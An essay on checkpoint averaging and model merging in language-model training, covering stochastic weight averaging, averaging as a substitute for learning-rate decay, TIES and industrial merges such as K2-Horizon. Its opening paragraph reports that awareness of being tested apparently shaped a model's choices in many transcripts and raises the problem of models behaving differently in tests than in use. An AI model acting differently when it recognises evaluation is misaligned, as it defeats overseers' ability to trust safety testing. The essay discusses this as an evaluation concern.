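The rarer a fault is, the more test runs it takes to rule it out. If a fault appears in a fraction p of runs, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. This falls to about 5% when n is 3/p, so ruling out a fault that appears once in a million runs, with 95% confidence, takes about three million clean runs. A developer with enough computers could run that many short tests on a model, far more than a person could go through. The result would apply only to situations like those in the tests, and only if the model behaved the same way in tests as in real use.

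Repeating a test that the model recognises can't fix that last problem, but looking inside the network may help. Anthropic gave investigators tools for reading Mythos 5.2's internal activity and had another model judge their findings. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that awareness of being tested appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. Amodei proposed using interpretability in this way, to check the results of blunter methods. But cheema points out that Anthropic gave little indication of whether that awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

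## Averaging checkpoints from a single training run

Checkpoint averaging combines several checkpoints of one training run, instead of choosing the best copy and discarding the others. It is the safest of the approximate operations because the checkpoints share a recent history. The theory behind it is older than large neural networks.

### From Polyak and Juditsky to stochastic weight averaging

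The idea comes from stochastic approximation, the study of methods that search for a best value using noisy measurements. These methods must shrink their steps over time, or noise will keep moving them away from the answer. The classic choice makes the nth step proportional to 1/n, but this works well only if the constant of proportionality suits the problem's curvature, which the user seldom knows.

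David Ruppert in 1988, and Boris Polyak and Anatoli Juditsky in 1992, proposed taking larger steps and averaging the positions visited. *Stochastic approximation with averaging of the iterates* (1993) summarises Polyak and Juditsky's result that if the steps shrink more slowly than 1/n, the average approaches the answer at the best possible rate, whatever the exact step sizes. Dippon and Renz (1997), in *Weighted Means in Stochastic Approximation of Minima*, found that weighted averages could match the long-run accuracy of a method that adapts to the curvature, without an advance estimate of how flat the problem might be.

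In *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization* (2018), Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues adapted the idea to neural networks and called it stochastic weight averaging. They took image classifiers that were fully or mostly trained and continued training them with a learning rate that either stayed constant or repeatedly fell and jumped back up. With a constant rate, they saved the weights after each epoch (one pass through the training data). They averaged the saved copies at the end. On ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, ten epochs of this raised accuracy by 0.8 percentage points for two networks and 0.6 for a third. Networks that store statistics about their internal signals also needed one more pass through the data to update those statistics for the averaged weights.

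At a constant learning rate, the weights never settle, because each step follows a gradient computed from a small sample of the data. They move around a region of good solutions and, according to Izmailov and colleagues, stay near its edge. Random movement in many dimensions has this effect because almost all random points lie at about the same distance from the centre. Picking the best checkpoint therefore can't reach the centre, but averaging several can get much closer to it. The averaged networks often had a slightly higher loss on the training data but made fewer errors on new images.

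### How much averaging can reduce the loss

A simple model shows how large the benefit can be. Suppose that near the best weights, W\*, the loss has the shape of a bowl:

L(W) = L(W\*) + ½ (W − W\*)ᵀ H (W − W\*)

The matrix H, called the Hessian, describes how steeply the bowl rises in each direction. Write d_i for the deviation of checkpoint i from the best weights. Its excess loss, the amount above the minimum, is ½ d_iᵀ H d_i. The average of k checkpoints deviates by the mean of the d_i, so its excess loss is

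(1/2k²) · Σ_i Σ_j d_iᵀ H d_j

The double sum has k terms that pair a checkpoint with itself and k(k − 1) that pair two different checkpoints. Suppose the deviations have a mean of zero and every checkpoint has the same expected excess loss, e. If the deviations are independent, the terms for different checkpoints cancel on average, leaving e/k. If any two deviations have correlation ρ, each of those terms is ρ times as large as a term for a single checkpoint, and the expected excess loss becomes

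e · (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k

Averaging ten independent checkpoints gives a factor of 0.1, which removes 90% of the excess loss. If ρ = 0.5, the factor is 0.55 and averaging removes only 45%. Adding more checkpoints can't reduce the factor below ρ, so averaging ten closely related checkpoints may remove less of the excess loss than averaging three that are far apart.

The correlation depends on how many steps separate the checkpoints. *Extra-Merge* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a model in which each step multiplies a deviation by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ the curvature in that direction, and then adds fresh noise. Checkpoints T steps apart then have a correlation of (1 − ηλ)^T. If ηλ is 0.001, the correlation is 0.90 at 100 steps, 0.37 at 1,000 and less than 0.01 at 5,000.

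Wide spacing has a drawback that this calculation leaves out. The weights are usually still improving during training, so older checkpoints tend to be worse. Suppose the first two weights of the toy network are correct, and the third is 1.4 at one checkpoint and 1.2 at the next as it approaches its best value of 1. The losses at these checkpoints are 0.16 and 0.04. Averaging the checkpoints gives a third weight of 1.3 and a loss of 0.09, which is slightly better than the mean of the two losses, 0.10, but more than twice the loss of the latest checkpoint.

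The distinction matters for a derivation in Li, Ma and colleagues' *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025), a study from ByteDance. They ask when the average has a lower loss than its checkpoints have on average, and arrive at this condition:

Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} d_iᵀ H d_j < (k − 1) · Σ_i d_iᵀ H d_i

They explain that the condition is easier to meet when the deviations point in somewhat opposite directions, but it always holds if H is positive definite, meaning that the bowl rises in every direction, and at least two checkpoints differ. Subtracting the left side from the right gives the sum, over all pairs, of (d_i − d_j)ᵀ H (d_i − d_j), which is then above zero, even for the two lagging checkpoints above. The condition guarantees that the averaged model does better than the checkpoints do on average. Only experiments can show whether it also beats the best or the latest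 checkpoint, one of which a developer would otherwise use.

### ByteDance's experiments

ByteDance's experiments covered an unusually wide range of language models. The dense models, which use all their weights for every token, had between 411 million and 70 billion weights. The others, which use only some of their weights for each token, ranged from 7 billion weights with 0.7 billion active to 200 billion with 20 billion active.

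Averaging checkpoints from the constant-rate stage helped at every model size the team reported. On the programming test HumanEval, it raised the score of a model with 13 billion weights from 31.1 to 36.6, about nine more problems solved, and that of a model with 100 billion weights from 54.3 to 61.6, about twelve more. Gains on some other tests were smaller, particularly for the larger models.

The effects of the number and spacing of checkpoints fit the bowl model. The team averaged 3, 6, 10 or 15 checkpoints of the 13-billion-weight model, saved 8 billion tokens apart. By the end of training, the average of 15 checkpoints scored nearly one point higher than the average of 3, and the team chose 10 as a compromise. Early in training, at 204 billion tokens, adding checkpoints made the result worse. If the checkpoints were then spaced 16 or 32 billion tokens apart, their average scored below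 the latest checkpoint alone, as expected when the weights are still moving quickly.

The best spacing between checkpoints was about 4 billion tokens for the model with 7 billion weights, 8 billion for the one with 13 billion, and 80 billion for the one with 100 billion. Giving recent checkpoints more weight helped early on but made little difference later, so the team mostly used the plain mean.

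### Averaging in place of learning-rate decay

All these gains are relative to checkpoints trained at a constant learning rate. Before releasing a model, developers usually lower the rate towards the end of training, which is called decay. With smaller steps, noise moves the weights less, so they settle towards the centre of the region. A fair test of averaging therefore has to compare it with decay.

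ByteDance made that comparison by forking the 13-billion-weight model after 1.4 trillion tokens and training both branches for another 250 billion, one at a constant learning rate and the other with a decaying rate. The average of the constant-rate checkpoints scored well above both branches at first, and about level with the decayed branch later. The constant-rate branch was also easier to extend, because extending a decayed run means going back to a checkpoint from before the decay or raising the rate again.

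Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WSM*, explained the similarity with algebra. In four successive checkpoints, W_0 to W_3, each one update apart, the first update is present in W_1, W_2 and W_3, the second in W_2 and W_3, and the third only in W_3. A plain mean of the four therefore counts the first update at three-quarters of its strength, the second at a half and the third at a quarter, which is a linear decay applied after the updates have been made.

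The method also works in reverse. If a developer wants the updates to count with strengths w_1, w_2, …, w_k, which must never increase, the checkpoints need the weights

c_k = w_k

c_j = w_j − w_(j+1) for j between 1 and k − 1

c_0 = 1 − w_1

The table shows three choices for the four checkpoints.

| Weights given to W_0, W_1, W_2, W_3 | First update | Second update | Third update |
|---|---|---|---|
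| 0, 0, 0, 1 (latest checkpoint only) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 (plain mean) | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.5, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Although the algebra is exact, averaging only approximates decay, because it rescales updates that training has already made. In a real decay run, the smaller early steps would lead to different weights, and therefore to different later gradients.

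Tian and colleagues tested whether averaging checkpoints could imitate learning-rate decay in a model with 16.3 billion weights. After 10.2 trillion tokens, they split training into two branches and trained each on another 400 billion tokens of high-quality data. The branch with a decaying learning rate averaged 62.67 across the benchmarks. The other branch kept the rate constant, and the plain mean of its checkpoints averaged 63.95. A weighted mean of the same checkpoints, with coefficients derived from a decay curve that falls quickly at first and then levels off, scored 64.06.

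This lead of about 1.3 points needs some caution because Tian and colleagues reported the best-scoring checkpoint from each method and tried several averaging windows, which gave averaging more chances to do well. The averaged model scored higher despite a slightly higher language-modelling loss than the decayed one (0.697 against 0.675), which they interpret as better generalisation. In separate comparisons on ordinary training data, at five points between 2 and 10 trillion tokens, the two methods performed similarly and averaging had a smaller advantage. Applying both methods, in either order, brought no lasting benefit.

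*When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (Ajroldi, Orvieto and Geiping, 2025), an evaluation on smaller models, also found that averaging works like a shorter learning-rate decay, but that the best results come from using the two together. It compared averaging with heavily tuned training methods on seven tasks, including translation, speech recognition and medical image reconstruction. Reaching the target scores took an estimated 636 processor-hours without averaging and 548 with a moving average of recent checkpoints, a saving of 14%. Final scores improved only slightly. A window of about 1% of the training run generally worked best.

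Ousherovitch and Wang (2026), in *Terminal Shrinkage Averaging Reveals a Schedule-Estimator Interaction in LLM Pretraining*, help explain why combining averaging with learning-rate decay only sometimes helps. They trained a language model with 286 million weights five times, lowering the learning rate to 5% of its peak. Replacing the final checkpoint with the mean of the last eight made predictions worse, but moving only 40% of the way from the final checkpoint to that mean improved them. After decay, little noise remains for averaging to remove, so a full average does more harm by including older weights than good by reducing noise.

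Stopping the learning rate's decay at 15% of its peak made the final checkpoint worse but improved the partial average. A developer who plans to average checkpoints should therefore keep the learning rate higher. The improvement was tiny, though. On a larger model, the error measure fell from 0.7202 to 0.7196, about 0.1%.

Averaging can also be part of training. The optimizer in *ScheduleFree+* (2026) keeps mixing the average back into the weights as it trains. This removes the need for a decay schedule, but the method performs extremely poorly without the mixing. Ordinary checkpoint averaging is easier to undo because it doesn't change the training run, so a developer can discard a bad average.

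### Two large training runs

NVIDIA used averages to track the progress of *Nemotron 3 Super*, its model with 120 billion weights. It saved a checkpoint about every 25 billion tokens and averaged those from the last 125, 250 or 500 billion tokens. During the constant-rate stage, the best of the three averages scored between 2 and 4 points higher than the latest checkpoint across 12 benchmarks. Choosing the best of three slightly overstates the benefit of averaging, but hardly enough to explain such a steady gap.

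The gap then shrank as NVIDIA lowered the learning rate over the last 5 trillion tokens, and had almost vanished by the end. In tests with the architecture of the smaller Nemotron 3 Nano, averages that imitated a decay of about 500 billion tokens beat real decay, but averages over windows of 1 trillion and 1.5 trillion tokens didn't. NVIDIA concluded that averaging works best as a substitute for short decays. It tested only one way of weighting the checkpoints, so a different formula might do better over long windows.

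The main benefit was that evaluation took less computation. A developer normally forks the run and decays the fork to find out how good a partly trained model will be after decay. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a project that still produces its finished checkpoints this way, with a decay of 100,000 steps for its dense model in the first phase. Averaging checkpoints gives a similar estimate within minutes. NVIDIA calculated that a developer with a schedule like its own might avoid two test decays of 1.5 trillion tokens and two of 0.5 trillion. These total 4 trillion tokens, or 16% of the computation for a 25-trillion-token run. This is an upper estimate, since a developer who would have run fewer test decays saves less.

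Although NVIDIA fully decayed the learning rate, the base model it selected for fine-tuning was an average of checkpoints spanning 500 billion tokens of training, rather than the last checkpoint.

The K2 Team relied on averaging more heavily. Five of the six *K2-Horizon* models kept their peak learning rate until the end of pre-training, and the team averaged their final checkpoints as a substitute for learning-rate decay. It averaged four checkpoints for the largest model; four for each of the models with 3.7 and 7 billion weights, saved 4,000 steps apart; and six for each of the two mid-sized models, saved 5,000 steps apart. These windows covered between 1% and 2.5% of pre-training, close to the range that Ajroldi and colleagues recommend. The smallest model used ordinary learning-rate decay and no averaging.

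The team still decayed the learning rate in the next stage, first raising it back to its peak and then lowering it to a tenth of that over about 1.1 trillion tokens. Tian and colleagues had found that starting a decay from an average gave only a temporary lead, so the averaging may have contributed little to the finished models. But it did give the team a usable model at the end of pre-training without a separate decay.

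Keeping the learning rate high may also have made training less stable. In the smallest K2-Horizon model, whose rate decayed throughout, 91% of loss spikes began in the first 40% of pre-training, compared with 43% to 67% in the constant-rate runs. The K2 Team suspects that the constant rate caused spikes to continue later in training. If so, extra restarts and rollbacks use up some of the computing time that averaging saves.

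### Continuing past the average

An average lags behind a run that is still improving, so continuing in the direction the averages are moving might help. Zhou and colleagues call this Extra-Merge. They picture the loss as a river valley. Individual checkpoints bounce between the steep walls, while their averages lie close to the river and move slowly downstream. The method finds the main direction of the last four averages and takes small steps along it from the newest one. It stops as soon as a step gives a worse result than the newest average.

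In the toy example, if successive averages of the third weight are 1.3 and 1.2, the method would try 1.19, 1.18 and so on towards 1. The method requires repeated testing but no gradients. Zhou and colleagues report lower loss on held-out data for language models with between 124 million and 2 billion weights.

Zhou and colleagues' evidence for the river is weaker. They found that more than 94% of the variation among five successive averages lay along a single line. But each average was the mean of eight checkpoints and shared seven of them with its neighbour. Five such averages from a random walk in a space with very many dimensions would have about 96% of their variation along one line, contrary to the paper's argument that smoothing a random walk would not produce a line. The lower loss is better evidence that the direction is useful.

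They also tried the method on Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion weights, using checkpoints from steps 130,000 to 140,000. The last checkpoint averaged 56.88 across four benchmarks, the plain mean 57.07, and the extrapolated model 57.47. The search used that same benchmark average to set how far to extrapolate, so the result couldn't score below the plain mean on those tests. Part of the extra 0.4 points may be luck that would disappear on new questions.

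### What developers gain

Checkpoint averaging mostly lets developers reach a given quality sooner, or see it without decaying the learning rate. Averaging raised the HumanEval score from 54.3 to 61.6, but comparisons with learning-rate decay suggest that the model had already learned most of what it needed for the higher score, and that noise in the weights was hiding it. Averaging can't add knowledge that was missing from the training data.

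Later training also tends to erase the advantage. When ByteDance continued training from an average instead of the latest checkpoint, the loss was slightly lower at first, but both versions ended up about the same. Starting fine-tuning from an average helped only sometimes. Tian and colleagues found a lasting difference, with fine-tuned scores of 64.07 for the averaged model and 62.90 for the decayed one, though they again reported the best epoch for each.

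Small projects can make these savings too. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes a small language model whose developers aimed to spend no more than $5,090 on training. Near the end of the run, they stopped lowering the learning rate and held it constant, then released the plain mean of six late checkpoints spanning only 469 steps. They chose a workable recipe without running a controlled comparison to find the best point for this.

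## Merging separately trained models

Checkpoints from a single run share nearly all their training, so their average rarely performs badly. Specialist models share only the training of their base model, and each then learns from different data towards a different goal. How well a merge works depends first on whether weights between those of the two networks also make a working network.

### Loss barriers

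Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, tested this by moving in a straight line from one network to another. Each point on the line is a weighted mean of the two, αW_1 + (1 − α)W_2, with α between 0 and 1. The midpoint is the plain average. If E stands for the error rate, the height of the barrier between the networks is

barrier = max_α E(αW_1 + (1 − α)W_2) − ½ · (E(W_1) + E(W_2))

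Two networks are linearly mode connected if this barrier is about zero. Frankle and colleagues accepted barriers of up to 2 percentage points to allow for noise. Researchers who measure the barrier using loss instead of error rate call it a loss barrier.

To find out how much shared training two networks need to be merged, Frankle and colleagues partly trained an image classifier, copied it, and finished training both copies with the images in different random orders. When they made the copies at the very start of training, interpolating between the finished copies' weights raised error to the level of random guessing for every network except the smallest, even though both copies had begun with identical weights. With enough shared training before the split, this rise in error disappeared. That took 3% of the run for ResNet-20, a small network, and 20% for the larger ResNet-50. A later split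 also leaves the copies less time to diverge, so the team repeated the test on two networks with a full-length run after every split, and got the same results.

Models fine-tuned from the same base separate only after pre-training, so there is usually little or no barrier between them. Even without a barrier, a merge can lose skills. In the toy example, specialist A computes 12x + 1, so on the input 1 with the answer 13 its loss is 0. Specialist B outputs 11, for a loss of 4. The loss falls steadily from B to A, so there is no barrier, but their average outputs 12, for a loss of 1. The merged network works but keeps only part of A's skill.

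### Neurons in a different order

Independently trained networks usually do have a barrier between them, and much of it comes from the order of their neurons. A network with two neurons is enough to show this:

y = v_1 · max(0, u_1 · x) + v_2 · max(0, u_2 · x)

In a network with two hidden neurons, neuron i multiplies the input x by a weight u_i and replaces negative results with zero. The network then multiplies each neuron's result by a second weight, v_i, and adds the two products. With (u_1, u_2, v_1, v_2) = (1, −1, 1, 1), the first neuron handles positive inputs, the second handles negative ones, and the network computes the absolute value of x. Swapping the neurons gives (−1, 1, 1, 1), which computes the same function. Averaging the two sets of weights gives (0, 0, 1, 1), which outputs 0 for every input.

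Shared ancestry avoids the problem because fine-tuning rarely makes neurons trade places. If two people fine-tune the first network and reach (1.2, −1, 1, 1) and (1, −1.4, 1, 1), the average is (1.1, −1.2, 1, 1), and each neuron still does its old job. Fine-tuned versions also stay close together. Song and Zheng give a limit on how much averaging can raise the loss L:

L(W_avg) − ½ · (L(W_1) + L(W_2)) ≤ (s/8) · ‖W_1 − W_2‖²

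Here s is the steepest curvature of the loss, and ‖W_1 − W_2‖ is the distance between the two sets of weights. Doubling the distance quadruples the possible damage. This is a worst case, so distant networks may still average well, but nearby ones are safer to average.

Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) tried to undo the reordering of neurons before averaging networks without a common ancestor, in *Git Re-Basin*. ResNet-50 has about 10^55,109 equivalent orderings, so nobody can check them all. Their fastest method takes seconds and needs no data. It goes through the layers one at a time and reorders one network's neurons so that their weights match the other network's as closely as possible, repeating until nothing changes. A second method pairs neurons that respond alike to the same inputs, and a third, much slower one searches for the ordering that gives the best average.

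Realignment completely removed the barrier between wide networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures, but removed only 67% of it on ImageNet. It failed for narrow networks and for networks early in training. Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed two solutions that no reordering could connect, so realignment's success depends on the kind of weights that ordinary training tends to produce. Song and Zheng add that signals inside a realigned average can still have the wrong distribution, which requires further correction.

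Ainsworth and colleagues also merged two networks trained on different data. One was trained on 80% of the pictures in half the categories and 20% of those in the other half, and the other was trained with these proportions reversed. After realignment, the merged network had a lower loss on the full range of pictures than either original, but not a higher accuracy. It also did worse than a network trained on all the data. Realignment can therefore make averaging possible, but it doesn't solve the problem of how to combine networks that have learned different things.

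### From plain averages to TIES

*Model soups* (2022) popularized averaging the weights of fine-tuned models. Developers used to fine-tune a model several times for one task, keep the version that scored best on held-out data, and discard the rest. The average of all the versions often performed better than the best single version, and it takes no more compute to run. Ainsworth and colleagues credit the method with the highest accuracy reported on ImageNet at the time. However, all the versions were trained for the same task, so averaging them is closer to checkpoint averaging than to combining different skills.

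To combine skills, researchers usually add several task vectors to the base model, with one strength λ for their sum. In *TIES-Merging*, Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023) identified two problems with summing or averaging task vectors. First, averaging lets unimportant changes from one model dilute important ones from another. Most changes in a task vector hardly matter. Across eleven tasks, keeping only the largest 20% and resetting the rest to zero gave about the same performance. Second, models may change the same weight in opposite directions, so that the changes cancel. This happened even with two models, and more often as the number of models grew.

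Their method, TIES, has three steps.

1. Trim each task vector by keeping its largest values and setting the others to zero.
2. For each weight, add up the remaining values and choose the sign of the total.
3. Average only the values that have the chosen sign, ignoring zeros.

The method then multiplies the result by λ and adds it to the base. The table shows a merge of three specialists, P, Q and R, across five weights. To keep the example small, each specialist retains two of its five values.

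| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 | Weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task vector of P | 4 | 0.3 | 3 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| Task vector of Q | −0.4 | 0.2 | −2 | 5 | 0.1 |
| Task vector of R | 0.1 | −0.2 | 1 | 3 | 0.3 |
| P after trimming | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Q after trimming | 0 | 0 | −2 | 5 | 0 |
| R after trimming | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Chosen sign | + | none | + | + | none |
| TIES result | 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
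| Plain mean, for comparison | 1.23 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 2.63 | 0.20 |

The first weight was important only for P. TIES keeps P's full change of 4, while the plain mean cuts it to less than a third. The third weight shows the drawback of TIES. Q needed this weight to fall by 2, but the majority outweighed Q, so it rises by 2.

TIES also can't detect interference between changes to different weights. Specialists A and C in the toy example changed different weights, so no signs clash, and TIES produces the same wrong slope of 24 as simple addition.

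Yadav and colleagues compared the methods on two language models (T5) and two image models (ViT). They used extra data to tune the settings of TIES and the weighted sum. The figures are average scores over several tasks.

| | T5-Base | T5-Large | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate specialists | 82.8 | 88.8 | 90.5 | 94.2 |
| One model trained on all the tasks | 83.6 | 88.1 | 88.9 | 93.5 |
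| TIES | 73.9 | 76.9 | 73.6 | 86.0 |
| Weighted sum of task vectors | 73.2 | 73.3 | 70.1 | 84.5 |
| Plain mean | 65.9 | 59.6 | 65.8 | 79.6 |

TIES scored highest of the merging methods, but 8 to 17 points below the specialists. Its advantage over the weighted sum was less consistent without tuning. On T5-Base, TIES with its default settings (keep 20%, λ = 1) scored 69.7, while a weighted sum with λ = 0.4 scored 73.2.

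### Merging public models at random

These tests used models that one team had fine-tuned for separate tasks. Anyone can download thousands of other fine-tuned models, which their makers never meant to combine. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) used four open models with between 3 and 8 billion weights, and 12 public fine-tuned versions of each. The versions of one model included one trained for programming, one for judging offers on the television show Shark Tank, one for safety, and one whose maker had removed its tendency to refuse requests.

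The team merged random groups of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 versions, with 15 groups of each size, as well as all 12 together. They used six methods and tested every result on 16 standard benchmarks. Only the simplest method, task arithmetic, reliably improved on the base model. Averaged over the four models, its change from the base was −0.02 points for groups of two, +0.50 for groups of four and +1.02 for all 12, and every group of six or more beat the base. TIES gained between 0.1 and 0.2 points. Two newer methods, TSV-Merge and Iso-C, break the weight changes down into their main directions and rebalance them. Both lowered scores, and with all 12 versions TSV-Merge lost 2.4 points and Iso-C lost 5.4.

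Such small gains could depend on how the team set each method's strength. For task arithmetic, they set λ to 1 and left on an option in the merging software that divides the sum of the task vectors by the number of vectors. Together, these settings make task arithmetic the same as plain averaging of the models. For TIES, they kept the largest 10% of values and set λ to 0.1, a tenth of its default, which helps explain why the merged models stayed so close to the base.

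TIES did best at a strength of 0.1, and its accuracy fell steadily as λ rose to 1.9, so the setting is less unfair to TIES than it looks. Keeping nearly all the values also helped, but the team ruled that out because it makes TIES almost identical to averaging. They chose the settings on the same benchmarks they used for the final results, which probably raised every method's scores slightly. Task arithmetic can't have gained much from this, since its accuracy hardly changed for any λ between 0.1 and 1.9. Without the division, however, its accuracy dropped quickly as λ rose. The study is therefore good evidence for plain averaging, but not for adding task vectors at full strength.

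Hitit and colleagues also report that averages of four or more versions beat the best single version for three of the four base models. This comparison is unreliable because, in their table, some single versions beat the one treated as best, and for one Qwen model three-quarters of them do. Comparing the averages with the base model avoids this problem. It also makes the gain more impressive in one respect, since only a quarter of the single versions beat their base.

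Most pairs of task vectors were nearly at right angles, which helps explain why averaging did little harm and little good. The mean of n equally long vectors at right angles to each other is 1/√n times as long as each of them, or 0.29 times for 12 versions. The average therefore stays much closer to the base than a typical version does, and it includes each version's own changes at only a twelfth of their strength.

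### Larger models and stronger bases

A year earlier, a team led by the main developer of TIES reported a more favourable result in *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (Yadav, Vu and colleagues, 2024). The team fine-tuned Google's PaLM-2 models, with between 1 and 64 billion weights, for eight kinds of task, such as summarising and answering questions. They ran 384 merges of two to eight specialists and expressed each score as a fraction of the relevant specialist's score.

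The base model made a large difference. Merging eight specialists instead of two lowered the score from 0.66 to 0.39 when they were made from the ordinary 8-billion-weight base model, but only from 0.91 to 0.86 when they were made from a version that already followed instructions well. Larger models merged better in nearly every comparison. At 64 billion weights the merging method hardly mattered, and Yadav and colleagues conclude that a plain average is enough for strong models of that size.

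The merged models also did better than their bases on kinds of task that none of the specialists had trained on. Among the larger instruction-following models, those merged from more than six specialists beat a single model trained on all eight kinds of task. This resembles the small general gain in Hitit and colleagues' study.

*Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that larger models need fewer specialists to come close to the lowest loss that merging can reach. In its tests with nine specialists, merging roughly 60% of them achieved over 90% of the improvement. Merging all nine gave a loss of 0.739 for models with half a billion weights and 0.430 for models with 32 billion. Larger models have a lower loss even without merging, so that difference doesn't measure how much easier they were to merge.

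A score of 0.86 can also make a merge look better than it is. Suppose the base model already reached 0.80 of the specialists' score before fine-tuning. The merge would then have kept only 0.06 of the 0.20 that fine-tuning added, or 30%. The share of the gain that survives is a better measure, because a strong base model makes high fractions easy to reach.

### K2-Horizon's five specialists

The best industrial evidence for merging comes from the largest *K2-Horizon* model. The K2 Team trained its five specialist models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely.

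The team used two merging formulas because the specialists had changed some parts of the network more selectively than others. In most layers, the model sends each token through only a few of 192 small sub-networks. Each specialist mainly changed the sub-networks that its own tasks used, so the team merged these with RAM, which averages a change only over the specialists that made it. If one specialist raised a weight by 0.003 and the other four didn't change it, RAM keeps the full 0.003, while a plain mean would keep 0.0006. If two specialists raised it, by 0.003 and 0.001, RAM raises it by 0.002.

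Every token passes through the attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text, so training had changed them in all five specialists. For these and the other sub-networks that process every token, the team used ISO-merger, a different method from Iso-C despite the similar name. Any weight matrix can be written as W = UΣVᵀ, where V holds input directions, U holds the matching output directions, and Σ holds the amount by which the matrix scales each input direction. ISO-merger keeps the base model's Σ and combines only the specialists' changes to U and V.

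It also adjusts for overlap, so that the merge contains each specialist's change once. If two specialists made the same change, each counts for half, but if their changes are at right angles, both count in full.

Before relying on this method, the K2 Team checked that it suited its specialists. When the team rebuilt each specialist with the base model's stretching factors, the result missed a median of only 1.4% of the specialist's change from the base. The directions had turned by a median of 1.6 to 3.8 degrees, depending on the specialist. Reinforcement learning had evidently left the specialists very close to their base.

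The table shows how much of each skill survived the merge. The last column gives the merged model's gain over the base as a percentage of the specialist's gain.

| Test | Base | Specialist | Merged | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (finding facts on the web) | 59.2 | 62.5 | 68.1 | 270% |
| τ³-Banking (customer service with tools) | 11.0 | 24.0 | 19.5 | 65% |
| GDPval (professional work) | 45.15 | 58.73 | 59.32 | 104% |
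| HLE (expert-level questions) | 15.9 | 20.5 | 20.0 | 89% |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 53.0 | 60.7 | 65.2 | 158% |
| Omniscience (avoiding false answers) | 15.1 | 20.8 | 34.9 | 347% |

Only the banking test showed a substantial loss. The merged model beat the specialists on four of the six measures, presumably because training in one field helped in another. Its score also rose from 37.8 to 46.1 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line, for which there was no specialist. Some of the differences may be luck. On IFBench, for example, the merged model's lead over the specialist amounts to 13 or 14 of 300 prompts. The K2 Team also didn't report results for a plain average of the same specialists, so it's unclear how much the elaborate formulas contributed.

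The merged model was not ready for release. It still had trouble with unfamiliar tool-use formats and got stuck in loops on Terminal-Bench, repeatedly trying to interrupt a program. The team fine-tuned it on another 330 billion tokens, which took 8.6 days, compared with 4.7 days for the reinforcement learning and a few minutes for the merge. The loops disappeared, and the Terminal-Bench score rose from 46.1 to 70.2. This gain was about three times the gain from the specialists and the merge combined.

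### Other laboratories

Cohere merged models at several points while building its language model for businesses. According to *Command A* (2025), the company trained the programming specialist with several different random seeds and averaged the best runs, usually two or three, in a way similar to a model soup. The average was always a better starting point for further training. For the multilingual specialist, averaging over seeds helped slightly in the first stage of fine-tuning and not at all in the next, which trained the model on people's preferences between answers. Cohere also found that reinforcement learning was more stable when it started from a merged model, and afterwards merged the result with that starting model.

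Hitit and colleagues cite Command A as a case where the final merged model kept much of its specialists' performance but did not surpass the specialists. This result is more modest than K2-Horizon's and probably more typical of a planned merge.

In 2026, several developers combined specialist models by distillation instead of merging, training one model to imitate several others. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes combining twelve specialists this way, and *Motif 3* (2026) describes combining seven. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists DeepSeek-V4, which used more than ten, and MiMo-V2-Flash. The developers' choice suggests that merging often loses too much, but it isn't a direct comparison of the two methods.

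*Branch and Consolidate* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, compared weight merging with distillation as ways to combine six specialists trained from one checkpoint. The checkpoint averaged 70.10 across the six fields, and the specialists, each in its own field, averaged 73.67. A plain average of the weights of the checkpoint and all six specialists scored 70.96, which is 96% of the specialists' score but only 24% of their gain over the checkpoint. A weighted sum of task vectors kept 37% of the gain, TIES kept 42%, and the team's distillation method kept 97%.

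All three merges also scored slightly below the original checkpoint in two of the six fields, general reasoning and business tasks that required tools. The overall average does not show these drops.

### How far the specialists have moved

K2-Horizon and Kuaishou each merged specialists that one team had trained from a single checkpoint, so planning alone can't explain why the results differ so much. The most likely reason is that Kuaishou's specialists had moved further from their checkpoint. After the fork, the K2 Team used only short runs of reinforcement learning, about 100 steps for the tool-use specialist, for example. Kuaishou's specialists first went through large-scale fine-tuning on examples. Liang and colleagues say this left them substantially far from their checkpoint, and note that merging has worked well in studies that used reinforcement learning alone. But the two companies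 also used different formulas and tests, so distance may not be the whole explanation.

*From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) gives more direct evidence, because it varied only the length of training. It compared specialists after 256 and 2,048 steps of fine-tuning. On language tasks, the longer training raised the specialists' own accuracy from 78.2% to 81.9%, but the merged models' accuracy fell by at least 2.4 points with every merging method. For image models, the specialists gained 1.6 points, while simple merges lost about 3. A developer who plans to merge should therefore stop training earlier than one who wants the best specialist. These results fit Hanson's expectation that copies become harder to combine the more they adapt to different work.

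Gains were small in Hitit and colleagues' study even though the average stayed close to the base, so distance doesn't explain the result. The choice of models and tests mattered more. The 16 benchmarks covered general knowledge and reasoning, so they didn't measure whether a merge kept a skill such as programming. Many of the versions had no clear speciality to add to the others', and some had opposite aims, such as a safety model's readiness to refuse requests and another model's lack of it, which a single average can't both keep.

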